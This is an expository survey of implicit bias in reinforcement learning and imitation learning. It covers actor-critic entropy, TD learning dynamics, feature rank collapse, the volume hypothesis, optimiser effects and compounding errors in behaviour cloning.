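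### Keeping several good actions open

Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates each action's Q-value. The Q-value is the total future reward that follows from taking the action, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) analyses a version with a softmax policy, in which the actor keeps a score for each action in each state and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. After each round, the actor adds a small multiple of the critic's estimates to the scores.

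Suppose there is one state and three actions, with Q-values of 1, 1 and 0, and all the scores start at zero. Once the updates have added a total of 5 times the Q-values, the scores are 5, 5 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. A policy that always took the first action would also get the maximum reward, but training does not move towards it because the first two actions receive identical updates. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, so the optimal policy with the highest entropy splits it equally among all the best actions in each state.

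The theorem of Hu and colleagues covers problems with finitely many states, in which rewards and average transitions are linear functions of known features. With high probability, every policy during training stays within a fixed distance of the highest-entropy optimal policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for a policy that never takes an action the reference policy takes. For m actions, the limit is

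ln m + 1/(1 − γ)².

The limit does not grow with the length of training, but it is loose. With four actions and γ = 0.9, it is about 101. In a one-state problem with two optimal actions, the probability of one of them could fall below 10⁻⁸⁸ without exceeding the limit. The theorem therefore rules out an optimal action's probability falling to zero, but it doesn't prove that training ends near an even split between the optimal actions.

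Hu and colleagues use the bias mainly to explain how the algorithm can learn from a single unbroken run, without resets or added random exploration. A policy that stays close to the reference keeps visiting the states it needs to learn about. Even so, they guarantee a total reward within ε of the best only after on the order of 1/ε¹⁶ steps.

The same spread of probability might help after a change. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by either of two equally short corridors, and someone blocks the left one. A policy that always goes left now fails, while one that picks a corridor at random succeeds half the time, or almost always if it can go back and try again. A policy that always goes right would do better still, so high entropy reduces the risk of total failure but does worse than a fixed choice that happens to be the open corridor. An optimal high-entropy policy also spreads probability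 only over the actions that were best in training. If the only open route were a third, slightly longer corridor, the policy would never take it. The theorem covers only the training environment, so any advantage after a change is a conjecture.

### Chasing a moving target

Value-based methods, such as DQN, learn Q-values and take the action with the highest one. Most of them use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains each prediction towards the next reward plus γ times the network's own prediction for the next state, rather than using the total reward from a complete run. Learning from one's own predictions is called bootstrapping.

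The target depends on the same weights as the prediction, but the usual algorithm treats it as fixed when computing the gradient, which makes the update a semi-gradient. The residual gradient method instead follows the true gradient of the squared error, including the target's dependence on the weights. *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents a small problem in which the two methods reach different policies from the same data.

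Every step in this problem has a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.9. The Q-value of an action is a weight for that action times a fixed positive number for the state, which is 0.1 for state 1, about 0.061 for state 2 and 0.161 for state 3. The training data consist of two transitions. From state 1, action 1 leads to state 2 and action 2 leads to state 3. Two pairs of weights fit both transitions exactly:

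- (−2.2, −4.2), for which action 1 is best in every state;
- (0.2, 2.2), for which action 2 is best in every state.

The data thus leave the policy completely undecided, including in states 2 and 3, where the learner has no example of any action.

Semi-gradient Q-learning cannot settle at the second pair. Suppose the weight for action 2 is slightly too high, by an amount d. The prediction for state 1 is then too high by 0.1d, but the target is too high by 0.9 × 0.161d, or 0.145d. The prediction is now below the target, so the update raises the weight further. The residual gradient includes the target's dependence on the weights and converges to this pair. When Yin and colleagues switched from the residual gradient to the semi-gradient after 25,000 steps, the weights left the second pair and settled at the first. A network with 100 hidden units behaved similarly.

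The semi-gradient's bias helps in this example, because the solution it avoids predicts positive returns even though every reward is negative. But the same feedback can also make training diverge, as it does here from some starting weights.

### Sharp differences first

Bootstrapping also affects the order in which a learner picks up the parts of a value function. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, derived this order for a lookup table, which stores one value per state. They split the values into patterns over the states. The error in a pattern shrinks with training time t as

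exp(−t(1 − γλ)),

where λ is 1 for a pattern that is the same in all states and −1 for one that reverses sign at every step of a run.

If two states alternate, with rewards of 1.9 and 0 and γ = 0.9, their true values are 10 and 9. If both estimates are too low by 1, the targets are too low by 0.9, and the measured error is 0.1. If one estimate is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the measured error is 1.9. TD learning therefore corrects errors in the difference between the two values 19 times faster than errors in their average.

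| Method, at t = 1 from zero | First state | Second state | Share of average learned | Share of difference learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 1.33 | 0.48 | 10% | 85% |
| Regression on total rewards | 6.32 | 5.69 | 63% | 63% |
| True values | 10 | 9 | | |

Early in training, the first state looks nearly three times as valuable as the second, although their true values differ by about a tenth. A neural network fitting such targets learns to separate states it should treat alike. Lyle and colleagues argue that this weakens interference, the effect of an update at one state on predictions at others. They also find that finite step sizes have a second-order effect that discourages interference while the targets are still erratic.

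Some interference is necessary for generalisation. A lookup table has none, so its values for unvisited states never change. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a 2022 thesis, notes that a network with zero interference likewise cannot extrapolate at all, although strong interference does not guarantee correct extrapolation.

To measure interference, Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one transition at a time and recorded how its predictions changed at many states. They arranged these changes in a matrix and estimated its rank, called the update rank. A lookup table, where each update affects only one state, has full rank, and a model with a single parameter has rank one. On Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank started low and rose markedly within about five million frames. It stayed low in networks trained without reward, whose targets have no sharp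 differences to fit. In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, a critic that shared no weights with the actor had a clearly higher update rank than the policy networks, at least early in training.

### Features that become too similar

Other experiments found networks that distinguish too little between states. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) counted how many independent directions account for 99% of the total strength of the features in a Q-network's last hidden layer. On Atari, after long training on a fixed dataset, the count was only 20 to 100 out of a possible 512. Performance usually fell as the count fell.

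Their control experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the collapse. It still happened with four times as much data, and when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy. On a small grid problem, it happened even when they restarted the network from scratch for each round of targets. The collapse disappeared when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards that runs had earned.

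They explain the effect with a model in which each round of training fits the current targets imperfectly and passes the result on to the next round. In the simplest case, a component of the reward that keeps a fraction s of its strength in each round has, after n rounds, a total strength of

1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹.

After one round, components with s = 0.9 and s = 0.1 are equally strong. After many rounds, their strengths approach 10 and 1.1, so the second contributes relatively little. In ordinary supervised learning, a bias towards low rank often helps, as in matrix completion. With bootstrapping, this bias can become so strong that the network can no longer represent the correct values. On the grid problem, where the correct Q-values are known, the best linear fit to them from the learned features got worse as the rank fell.

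A later paper derives a more specific bias. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, consider an overparameterised network, in which many settings of the weights make the TD error zero. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent keeps moving the weights among these settings. Under simplifying assumptions about this noise, the weights can settle only where the following quantity is stationary in the directions that the data leave free:

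Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′).

Here (s, a) is a state and action, (s′, a′) is the pair that follows, and ∇Q lists how sensitive a prediction is to each weight. The first term also appears in supervised learning and favours small sensitivities. The second term is specific to TD learning and has a minus sign, so it favours weights that make the predictions for consecutive pairs respond similarly to weight changes. In the network's last layer, this means a large dot product between the two pairs' features.

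Whether this does harm depends on the next action. If the pair (s′, a′) also occurs in the data as a starting pair, the first term limits its sensitivity. But Q-learning uses the action with the highest current Q-value, which the dataset may not contain in that state. Nothing then limits that pair's features, and the dot product can grow. In tests on two Atari games, feature dot products kept growing under Q-learning but levelled off at low values when the targets, though still bootstrapped, used only recorded actions.

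Large dot products can make the target move away as training moves the prediction toward it, as in the problem of Yin and colleagues. Suppose a state has the single feature 1, the next state has the feature 2, and γ is 0.9. Raising the weight by 1 raises the prediction by 1 and the target by 1.8, so the gap widens. Kumar and colleagues also started training from a Q-network that already played well and had small dot products. Its performance dropped at once and the dot products rose, even though the training loss stayed small.

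Their remedy, DR3, adds the feature dot products to the training loss as a penalty. They combined it with two existing methods for learning from fixed datasets: CQL, which penalises erroneous Q-values, and REM, which uses an ensemble of Q-functions. The table gives normalised scores across 17 Atari games, averaged over training.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
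| Random 1% of recorded play | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% of recorded play | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% of recorded play | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

DR3 improved every score, though performance still declined from its peak in long training. In the paper's comparison, DR3 improved CQL by 31.5%, while an earlier penalty aimed directly at the rank of the features improved it by 14.1%.

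This rank collapse can be consistent with the finding that TD learning separates states too sharply, because the two results concern different quantities. The collapse is in the rank of the last layer's features, while the update rank reflects changes to all the weights. A network could have few active features and still change its predictions state by state, because its earlier layers also change. The training conditions differ too. The rank collapse is most severe when an algorithm makes many updates on little or no new data, whereas Lyle and colleagues attribute the loss of interference to the erratic targets of early training.

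### Tests on new levels and altered inputs

Direct evidence about unfamiliar conditions is scarcer. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) reports that lower interference in TD learning correlates with a larger gap between performance in training and on new data. It reports the opposite for supervised learning with early stopping. The correlation does not establish that low interference causes the gap.

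Lyle and colleagues tried to remove the effect of TD learning after training. They trained agents with PPO on only 10 levels of each ProcGen game. PPO's critic learns from its own predictions and, in this version, shares most of its network with the actor. They then trained a new network to copy the finished policy, which is called distillation. On levels drawn from each game's full range, the copies matched or beat the originals, and did significantly better in five games, including *bigfish* and *climber*. In a test on Atari, networks that copied a trained DQN agent changed their chosen actions less when the researchers added noise to the images.

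The copy generalised better than the original network even though it learned from that network's policy, which suggests that the way the original was trained hurt its generalisation. However, the experiment does not isolate TD learning as the cause. The copy also started from fresh weights and learned from fixed targets, and either could have helped. The benefit varied a good deal between games.

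Among the other biases, only the H-infinity limit has a proven benefit under new conditions. It guarantees stability for a stated range of changes to a linear system. The benefits of the rest are conjectured. DR3 was scored on the same Atari games that supplied its data, so its results do not show whether keeping features distinct helps on unfamiliar levels. The high-entropy bias of actor-critic methods could plausibly help when a familiar route closes, but the theorem about it does not bound performance in that case.

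## Is it gradient descent, or the network and its inputs, that decides?

The case for implicit bias assumes, as Vardi does, that most parameter settings that fit the training data do badly on new data. Some researchers dispute this. If most settings that fit the training data also did well on new data, almost any way of finding one would work, even guessing, and good generalisation would be due to the design of the network. Researchers have tested the assumption by changing the search method, the network, the optimiser, or the inputs and rewards, one at a time.

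### Guessing the weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that parameter settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than those that fit it but generalise badly. They tested it with a procedure called guess and check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise draws again. Random guessing between two classes would correctly label all of 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries and all of 32 about once in four billion, so these tests have to use small training sets.

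Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an image network with over 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. A network of this size can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet when they compared networks with similar training losses, the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They acknowledge that SGD does much better when the losses aren't matched, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses.

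*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) shows that the comparison between SGD and guessing also depends on SGD's starting weights. The paper used each method to produce 2,000 networks from 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. When SGD, like guessing, started from weights between −1 and 1, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. Weights this large produce large outputs, so once every training image is classified correctly, the loss and its gradient almost vanish and training practically stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Smaller weights did not help guessing, because scaling down a layer of these networks doesn't change which class gets the higher score. SGD also improved almost every guessed network it started from. In this experiment, networks that did well on test images were a small minority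 of those that fit the training images.

The result may depend on the amount of training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, cite Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that, with larger training sets, a typical network that fits the training data did at least as well as a trained one in many models. To study the sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings fit all the training images and reach each test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids accuracies it has already visited often and so also finds rare ones. The table shows test accuracies for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights, on two ten-class datasets.

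| Dataset | Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the network's own bias matters more as data accumulate. But the accuracy gap between gradient descent and the typical random fit would inevitably narrow somewhat, because both accuracies are rising towards 100%. On MNIST, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

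Results also differ on which networks guessing works well for. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved SGD but left guessing about the same, while adding layers made guessing worse and SGD either worse or no better. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. In the networks of Pakman and colleagues, width usually helped random fits slightly and depth had mixed effects. Proofs for matrix factorisation show that guess and check generalises worse as the factors get wider, eventually becoming inferior to gradient descent, but better as the number of factors grows.

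Guessing can work because many weight settings compute the same function, and in ordinary networks simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues hold under a different loss function but disappear in a network designed to have no bias towards simple functions. If a single guess has probability p of computing the correct function, guess and check needs about 1/p guesses to find it. The number of training examples needed to rule out the wrong functions guessed before it grows only with log(1/p), which is about 14 when p is one in a million. On this account, the volume hypothesis describes a simplicity bias that comes from the network rather than the optimiser.

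Guessing weights at random also works well near a good starting point. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models 5,000 times, kept the 50 best versions and let them vote on answers. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on tasks such as arithmetic and programming, though some of the gains came from better-formatted answers. The share of random changes that improved a model rose with the model's size and was negligible in small models. Gradient descent had produced the starting weights, so the experiment suggests only that the choice of method matters less late in training.

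For a linear controller, we can work out by hand what guessing would do. In the two-dimensional LQR system described earlier, k governs the response at the training start e₁ and m the response at the unseen start e₂. The excess training cost is

(1 + k)² × (1 + (1 + m)²),

which is zero whenever k = −1. Suppose we draw k and m evenly between −2 and 2, leave the other entries at zero, and keep every controller whose excess cost is tiny. The closer m is to its ideal value of −1, the more error in k the cost tolerates, so volume does favour good controllers. But the effect is weak. The average score from e₂ is about 1.5, where 0 is perfect and doing nothing scores 1. Drawing between −1 and 1 brings it down only to about 1.05. Policy gradient reached 0.57 with very small steps and 0.25 with a large one, so in this system the good behaviour comes mainly from the algorithm.

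### A Bayesian version of the volume hypothesis

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, precisely describes such volumes for a Bayesian learner. This learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings rather than choosing one. It weights each setting by its starting probability and by how well it predicts the data, so a region of parameter space counts for more if its settings fit the data better or if it is larger.

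Let K be the distance between a setting's predictions and the truth, so that K = 0 is a perfect fit. The theory concerns how quickly the volume of settings with K below a small ε shrinks as ε does. With two parameters and K = a² + b², these settings fill a disc of area πε. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example K = a²b², which arises, up to a constant, when a model computes abx and the right answer is always zero. The fit is perfect whenever either parameter is zero, so the near-perfect settings form a cross along the two axes. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22, roughly 700 times as much.

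In general the volume shrinks as

ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m, here, is a whole number called the multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In a model without redundancy λ is half the number of parameters, and redundancy lowers it. Watanabe proved, under certain regularity conditions, that after n examples a Bayesian learner's expected error on fresh data is about λ/n. Among regions that fit perfectly, those with the smallest λ also take a growing share of the weight. Ignoring the logarithms, a region's weight falls as n^(−λ), so a region with λ = 1/2 gains tenfold on one with λ = 1 each time the data increase a hundredfold.

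Gradient descent, by contrast, follows one path from one starting point. On K = a²b², with very small steps, a² and b² fall at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. A path from (0.8, 0.5) therefore ends near (0.62, 0). The Bayesian learner's weight slowly gathers around (0, 0), but gradient descent reaches that point only if a and b start out equal in size. Both learners end up with the same function here, because every point on the axes computes the same one. In a network where different regions of parameter space compute different functions, the model's behaviour could depend on which learner is used.

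Levine calls the link to gradient descent a central open question. One reason to expect some connection is that other researchers have derived SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update. Adding suitable random noise to each step of gradient descent also turns it into a way of sampling from the Bayesian posterior over the weights. Researchers use this to estimate λ around the solution a network has reached, and in fairly small networks the estimate jumps as new internal structure forms.

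Even a proven link would not show what happens on unfamiliar inputs, because the λ/n formula applies to new data from the training distribution. If two solutions agree on that distribution and differ elsewhere, the theory predicts a preference for the one with the smaller λ, whether or not the designer wanted it.

### Irrelevant inputs and additional layers

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues changed the network but kept the training algorithm the same. They define observational overfitting as an agent's reliance on parts of its observation that track reward in training but are irrelevant to the task. They found it in agents trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where moving right earns reward. The agents responded strongly to the on-screen timer and scoreboard, and an agent that saw only these could still reach the training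 target. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

In an LQR version of the problem, the controller receives 1,100 numbers. The first 100 encode the state the same way in every level, while the other 1,000 encode it differently in each level. A controller trained on a single level can use either encoding or any mixture of the two.

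Every observation contains both encodings at equal strength, so plain gradient descent from zero weights learns to take half of the control from each. In a new level the second encoding is scrambled, so the controller applies about half the push it needs, plus some noise. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves some reliance on the irrelevant part.

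They then added linear layers to the controller, so that K became a product of matrices, as in deep matrix factorisation. The deeper controllers could express exactly the same rules as the original, but the gap between training levels and new levels shrank when they added layers or widened the middle layer of a two-layer controller. The overall matrix also had a smaller norm but not a lower rank, so the explanation of depth from matrix completion doesn't carry over to this case. Since the possible controllers and the algorithm stayed the same, the improvement must come from how the parameterisation changes the path of gradient descent.

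Size had a surprising effect in neural networks too. In one test, Song and colleagues removed the useful encoding, so that a policy could succeed only by memorising individual levels. A network with 600,000 parameters could memorise 30 levels but not 50. One with 622,000 memorised 2 but not 5, and one with 823,000 could not memorise even 2. On CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the largest of the three did best on new levels and the smallest did worst.

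They also trained 16 well-known image and attention networks on 100 levels of CoinRun. All scored 9 or 10 in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. AlexNet and Inception-ResNet-v2 both had perfect training scores, but scored 3 and 6.5 on new levels. Depth alone does not explain the range, because versions of ResNet with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5 and 5.5. Some of the differences may come from the networks receiving images of different sizes. In a separate test, larger fully connected networks did better on CoinRun, but they trained on an unlimited supply of levels and may simply have learned the game better.

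A more recent claim about size is harder to assess. In supervised learning, the error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows or trains for longer, a pattern called double descent. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary signs of it in five actor-critic networks on Frozen-Lake, a small grid game. But they measured the policy's entropy during training and left its performance in new environments to later work. Entropy can fall as a policy becomes more certain of its actions, whether or not those actions would work elsewhere.

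### The same network with a different optimiser

Muon is a fast optimiser used to train recent language models, including DeepSeek-V4. An ordinary update to a weight matrix combines patterns of different strengths, and Muon makes those strengths approximately equal before applying the update. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied how this affects the simplicity bias of gradient descent.

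In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, as in matrix factorisation, and takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a pattern of strength s. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of Muon, learns all patterns at the same speed. Both layers grow at a constant rate, so their product grows as the square of time, and a pattern of strength s is complete in time proportional to √s. A pattern four times as strong as another therefore takes gradient descent a quarter of the time to learn, but takes spectral gradient descent twice as long.

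One experiment tested whether this affects behaviour on new combinations of inputs and outputs. A linear network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels. Each number had to map to the same one of four vectors, whichever source and channel were used. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these perfectly. SGD also got the other 35 right, while spectral gradient descent failed on pairings left out of training. The shared hidden layer had a rank of about 4 under SGD, which is all the task needs, and a much higher effective rank under spectral gradient descent. The difference came from the optimiser, since the architecture, data and loss were identical.

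The preference for strong patterns can also do harm. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position revealed the digit, and tested the networks on images without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and did better than Muon. When the pixel was bright enough, it became the stronger pattern and Muon did better. These comparisons use the best accuracy each network reached during training, measured on images without the pixel, so a designer who had no such images would not know when to stop training.

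### Different inputs and rewards

The same confusion about causes arises when researchers compare neural networks with programs. A programmatic policy is a short program in a specialised language, such as a few rules that turn a car's sensor readings into steering and acceleration. Several influential papers reported that these policies cope better with new conditions than neural networks do. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three benchmarks from those papers, which involved car racing, a robot on a grid, and parking. After a few changes to their training, the neural policies matched or outperformed the programs in new conditions.

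*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) covers the same benchmarks and details two of the changes. In the racing simulator, neural policies had completed laps faster than the programs on the training tracks but generalised worse to other tracks. The paper's hypothesis was that the programs coped with sharper turns because they drove more slowly. A neural driver trained with a new reward that made it more cautious about speed completed a track on which one trained with the original reward had crashed. On the grid, simple fully connected networks generalised to 100 by 100 grids once they received fewer observations and their own previous action.

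These changes reduce the role of implicit bias rather than revealing it. The new reward changes which behaviour is best in training, and removing observations leaves the policy with fewer misleading cues. Rajabpour and colleagues distinguish two requirements for any representation. It must be able to express a policy that generalises, and the search method must be able to find that policy. Neural networks met the first requirement in all three benchmarks, but needed different inputs or rewards to meet the second. Programs may still have an advantage in tasks that need structures such as stacks and queues, which neural networks have difficulty learning.

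The way inputs are encoded can affect a policy's behaviour even when the information they carry is the same. In a simplified coin-collecting game, according to Levine, the encoding determines which goal a linear policy pursues.

### Can the contributions be separated?

An experiment that changes only the optimiser, the depth or the inputs can show that this factor matters in a particular problem. It can't establish a fixed share of the success due to gradient descent, because the effect of gradient descent depends on the network. In the task with seven sources and seven channels, a single matrix initialised at zero and connecting every source directly to every channel would fail on unseen pairings even with SGD, because the entries for those pairings would stay at zero. The layered network also fails when trained with spectral gradient descent, so success in this task requires both the layers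 and ordinary gradient descent.

Researchers can separate the effects of the architecture and the optimiser more narrowly when they can also find weights by guessing. If a change to the network affects guessed and trained networks alike, as depth did for Peleg and Hein, the architecture is enough to explain the effect. If it affects only the trained networks, as width did, the explanation has to include the optimiser. This method has so far worked for small image classifiers, tested on images from the same source as the training data. For linear controllers, researchers can use the equations instead. A neural-network policy that has to act correctly over thousands of steps is far too hard to find by guessing, so the evidence there comes from changing one part of the training at a time.

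## Why do policies trained by imitation fail off the demonstrated path?

A controller trained by policy gradient makes mistakes early on that take it to states where it would otherwise get no practice. Imitation learning usually lacks this benefit. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, engineers record the states an expert visits and the actions the expert takes, then train a policy by supervised learning to predict the action from the state. A skilled expert rarely needs to recover from a mistake, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. The policy's own small errors can take it to unfamiliar states, where its behaviour depends largely on implicit bias.

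### How small errors add up

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then its expected total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake at any of the T steps can raise the cost of every step after it.

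If a car leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step and its policy never learned to steer back, it spends an average of about 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step run and about 368 in a 1,000-step run. A run ten times as long therefore has about 75 times as many steps off the road. A policy with the same error rate that returned to the road at once would average only 0.1 and 1. The worst-case bound, T²ε for T steps and error rate ε, gives 10 and 1,000, and in some problems the total error does grow in proportion to T².

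Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these examples to the data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats.

DAgger's guarantee depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Suppose a single wrong action, followed by expert control, adds at most u to the total cost. After enough rounds, the excess cost of the best policy found is about uTε, where ε now measures errors in the states the learners visit. If an expert could bring the car back within three steps, u is about 3. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert to label new states, and a type of policy that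 can imitate the expert well in all of them.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy cloned from a human player's steering did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 images each, the kart no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the policy learned to get free.

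### The same demonstration in two systems

The two-dimensional swap system shows how implicit bias affects a policy trained by imitation. Without control, the state alternates between e₁ and e₂. An expert who starts at e₁ applies the control −e₂, which cancels the drift, and the state is zero from then on. The demonstration therefore contains one informative example, the pair (e₁, −e₂), followed by zeros.

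If we fit a linear controller to this demonstration by gradient descent from zero, it learns to output −e₂ at e₁, but its output at e₂ stays zero, as in linear regression. Cloning therefore produces the non-extrapolating baseline controller of Razin and colleagues, whereas policy gradient partly corrects the output at e₂ because its first run passes through that state.

The harm from outputting zero at e₂ depends on the system's dynamics. In the swap system the harm is modest, because the state moves from e₂ to e₁, where the cloned response is correct, and reaches zero one step late. Now suppose that e₁ still moves to e₂, but e₂ doubles at every step instead of moving back. The expert's demonstration from e₁ is unchanged, so cloning produces the same controller, but an error of 0.001 along e₂ now grows to more than 1 in ten steps.

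Noise injection, which adds small pushes to the expert's controls during the demonstration, would distinguish the two systems. If 0.1e₂ is added to the expert's first control, the state lands on 0.1e₂ instead of zero, and the expert's next control is −0.1e₁ in the swap system and −0.2e₂ in the other. Gradient descent on this longer recording, with the expert's intended controls as labels, learns the correct response along e₂ in either system, though a hundred times more slowly than along e₁ because the state is a tenth as long. DAgger would collect a similar example if the first clone were slightly wrong at e₁. If the clone were already exact there, its runs from e₁ would never reach e₂, and DAgger would add nothing useful.

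### When actions are continuous

In the T²ε bound, any action that doesn't exactly match the expert's is an error. This makes sense for button presses but not for steering angles, because a policy that is off by a thousandth of a degree at every step has an error rate of 1, which makes the bound useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can compound much faster in this case. They consider "simple" policies, whose action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that does not depend on the state. They construct a family of problems in which such a policy can achieve a small average error ε in the expert's states. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, some problem in the family makes the expected extra cost over H steps at least a constant times

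1.05ᴴ × ε,

up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

This happens even though every system in the family is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away, both without control and under the expert's control. Two one-dimensional systems, where x′ is the next state, show how stability can still be lost. In the first, x′ = 0.9x + u and the expert applies u = −0.9x. In the second, x′ = −0.9x + u and the expert applies u = 0.9x. Both systems are stable without control, and each expert brings its system to zero in one step. But if the second expert's rule controls the first system, the state grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step.

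In the proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two such systems it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the expert in the demonstrated states. Any simple policy the learner chooses either imitates the expert badly or destabilises one of the systems. The result therefore holds for any training algorithm, including reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. An implicit bias that suited one system would be wrong for the other.

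Some remedies involve more complicated policies. With action chunking, a policy outputs several actions at once and executes them without checking the state in between. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so its randomness can vary from state to state. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, ordinary cloning suffered badly from compounding errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. By the end of the run, though, applying no control had worked better than every learned policy, because the system was stable on its own.

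In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that executing actions in sufficiently long chunks keeps a learned policy stable if the system is stable without feedback. For systems that are unstable without feedback, where chunking offers no such protection, they analyse noise injection, which adds examples in the directions around the expert's path where errors grow fastest. Without this noise, an optimal expert's demonstrations may never cover these directions.

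Simchowitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data. If the system may be unstable, no algorithm or type of policy learning from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in error. But if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the surrounding states, plain behaviour cloning works, even when the system is unstable without control.

### Noise left over from training

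Even with plentiful data, a cloned policy's performance can change sharply from one training update to the next. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) removed as many other sources of error as they could. Their main task was making a simulated two-legged robot walk. The expert was a deterministic neural network, and the simulation was deterministic too. The imitator trained on 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each and was large enough to represent the expert. During training, the cloning loss fell smoothly, but the reward in actual runs swung up and down, sometimes between consecutive updates.

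Block and colleagues ran 278 variations of their experiments. Changing the network's size or design did not stop the swings, nor did standard regularisation or an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. Larger batches and a fast-shrinking step size reduced them but made training much slower. The cause is therefore the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Each update shifts the weights slightly, which makes almost no difference to any one predicted action, but the feedback loop amplifies that difference over hundreds of steps.

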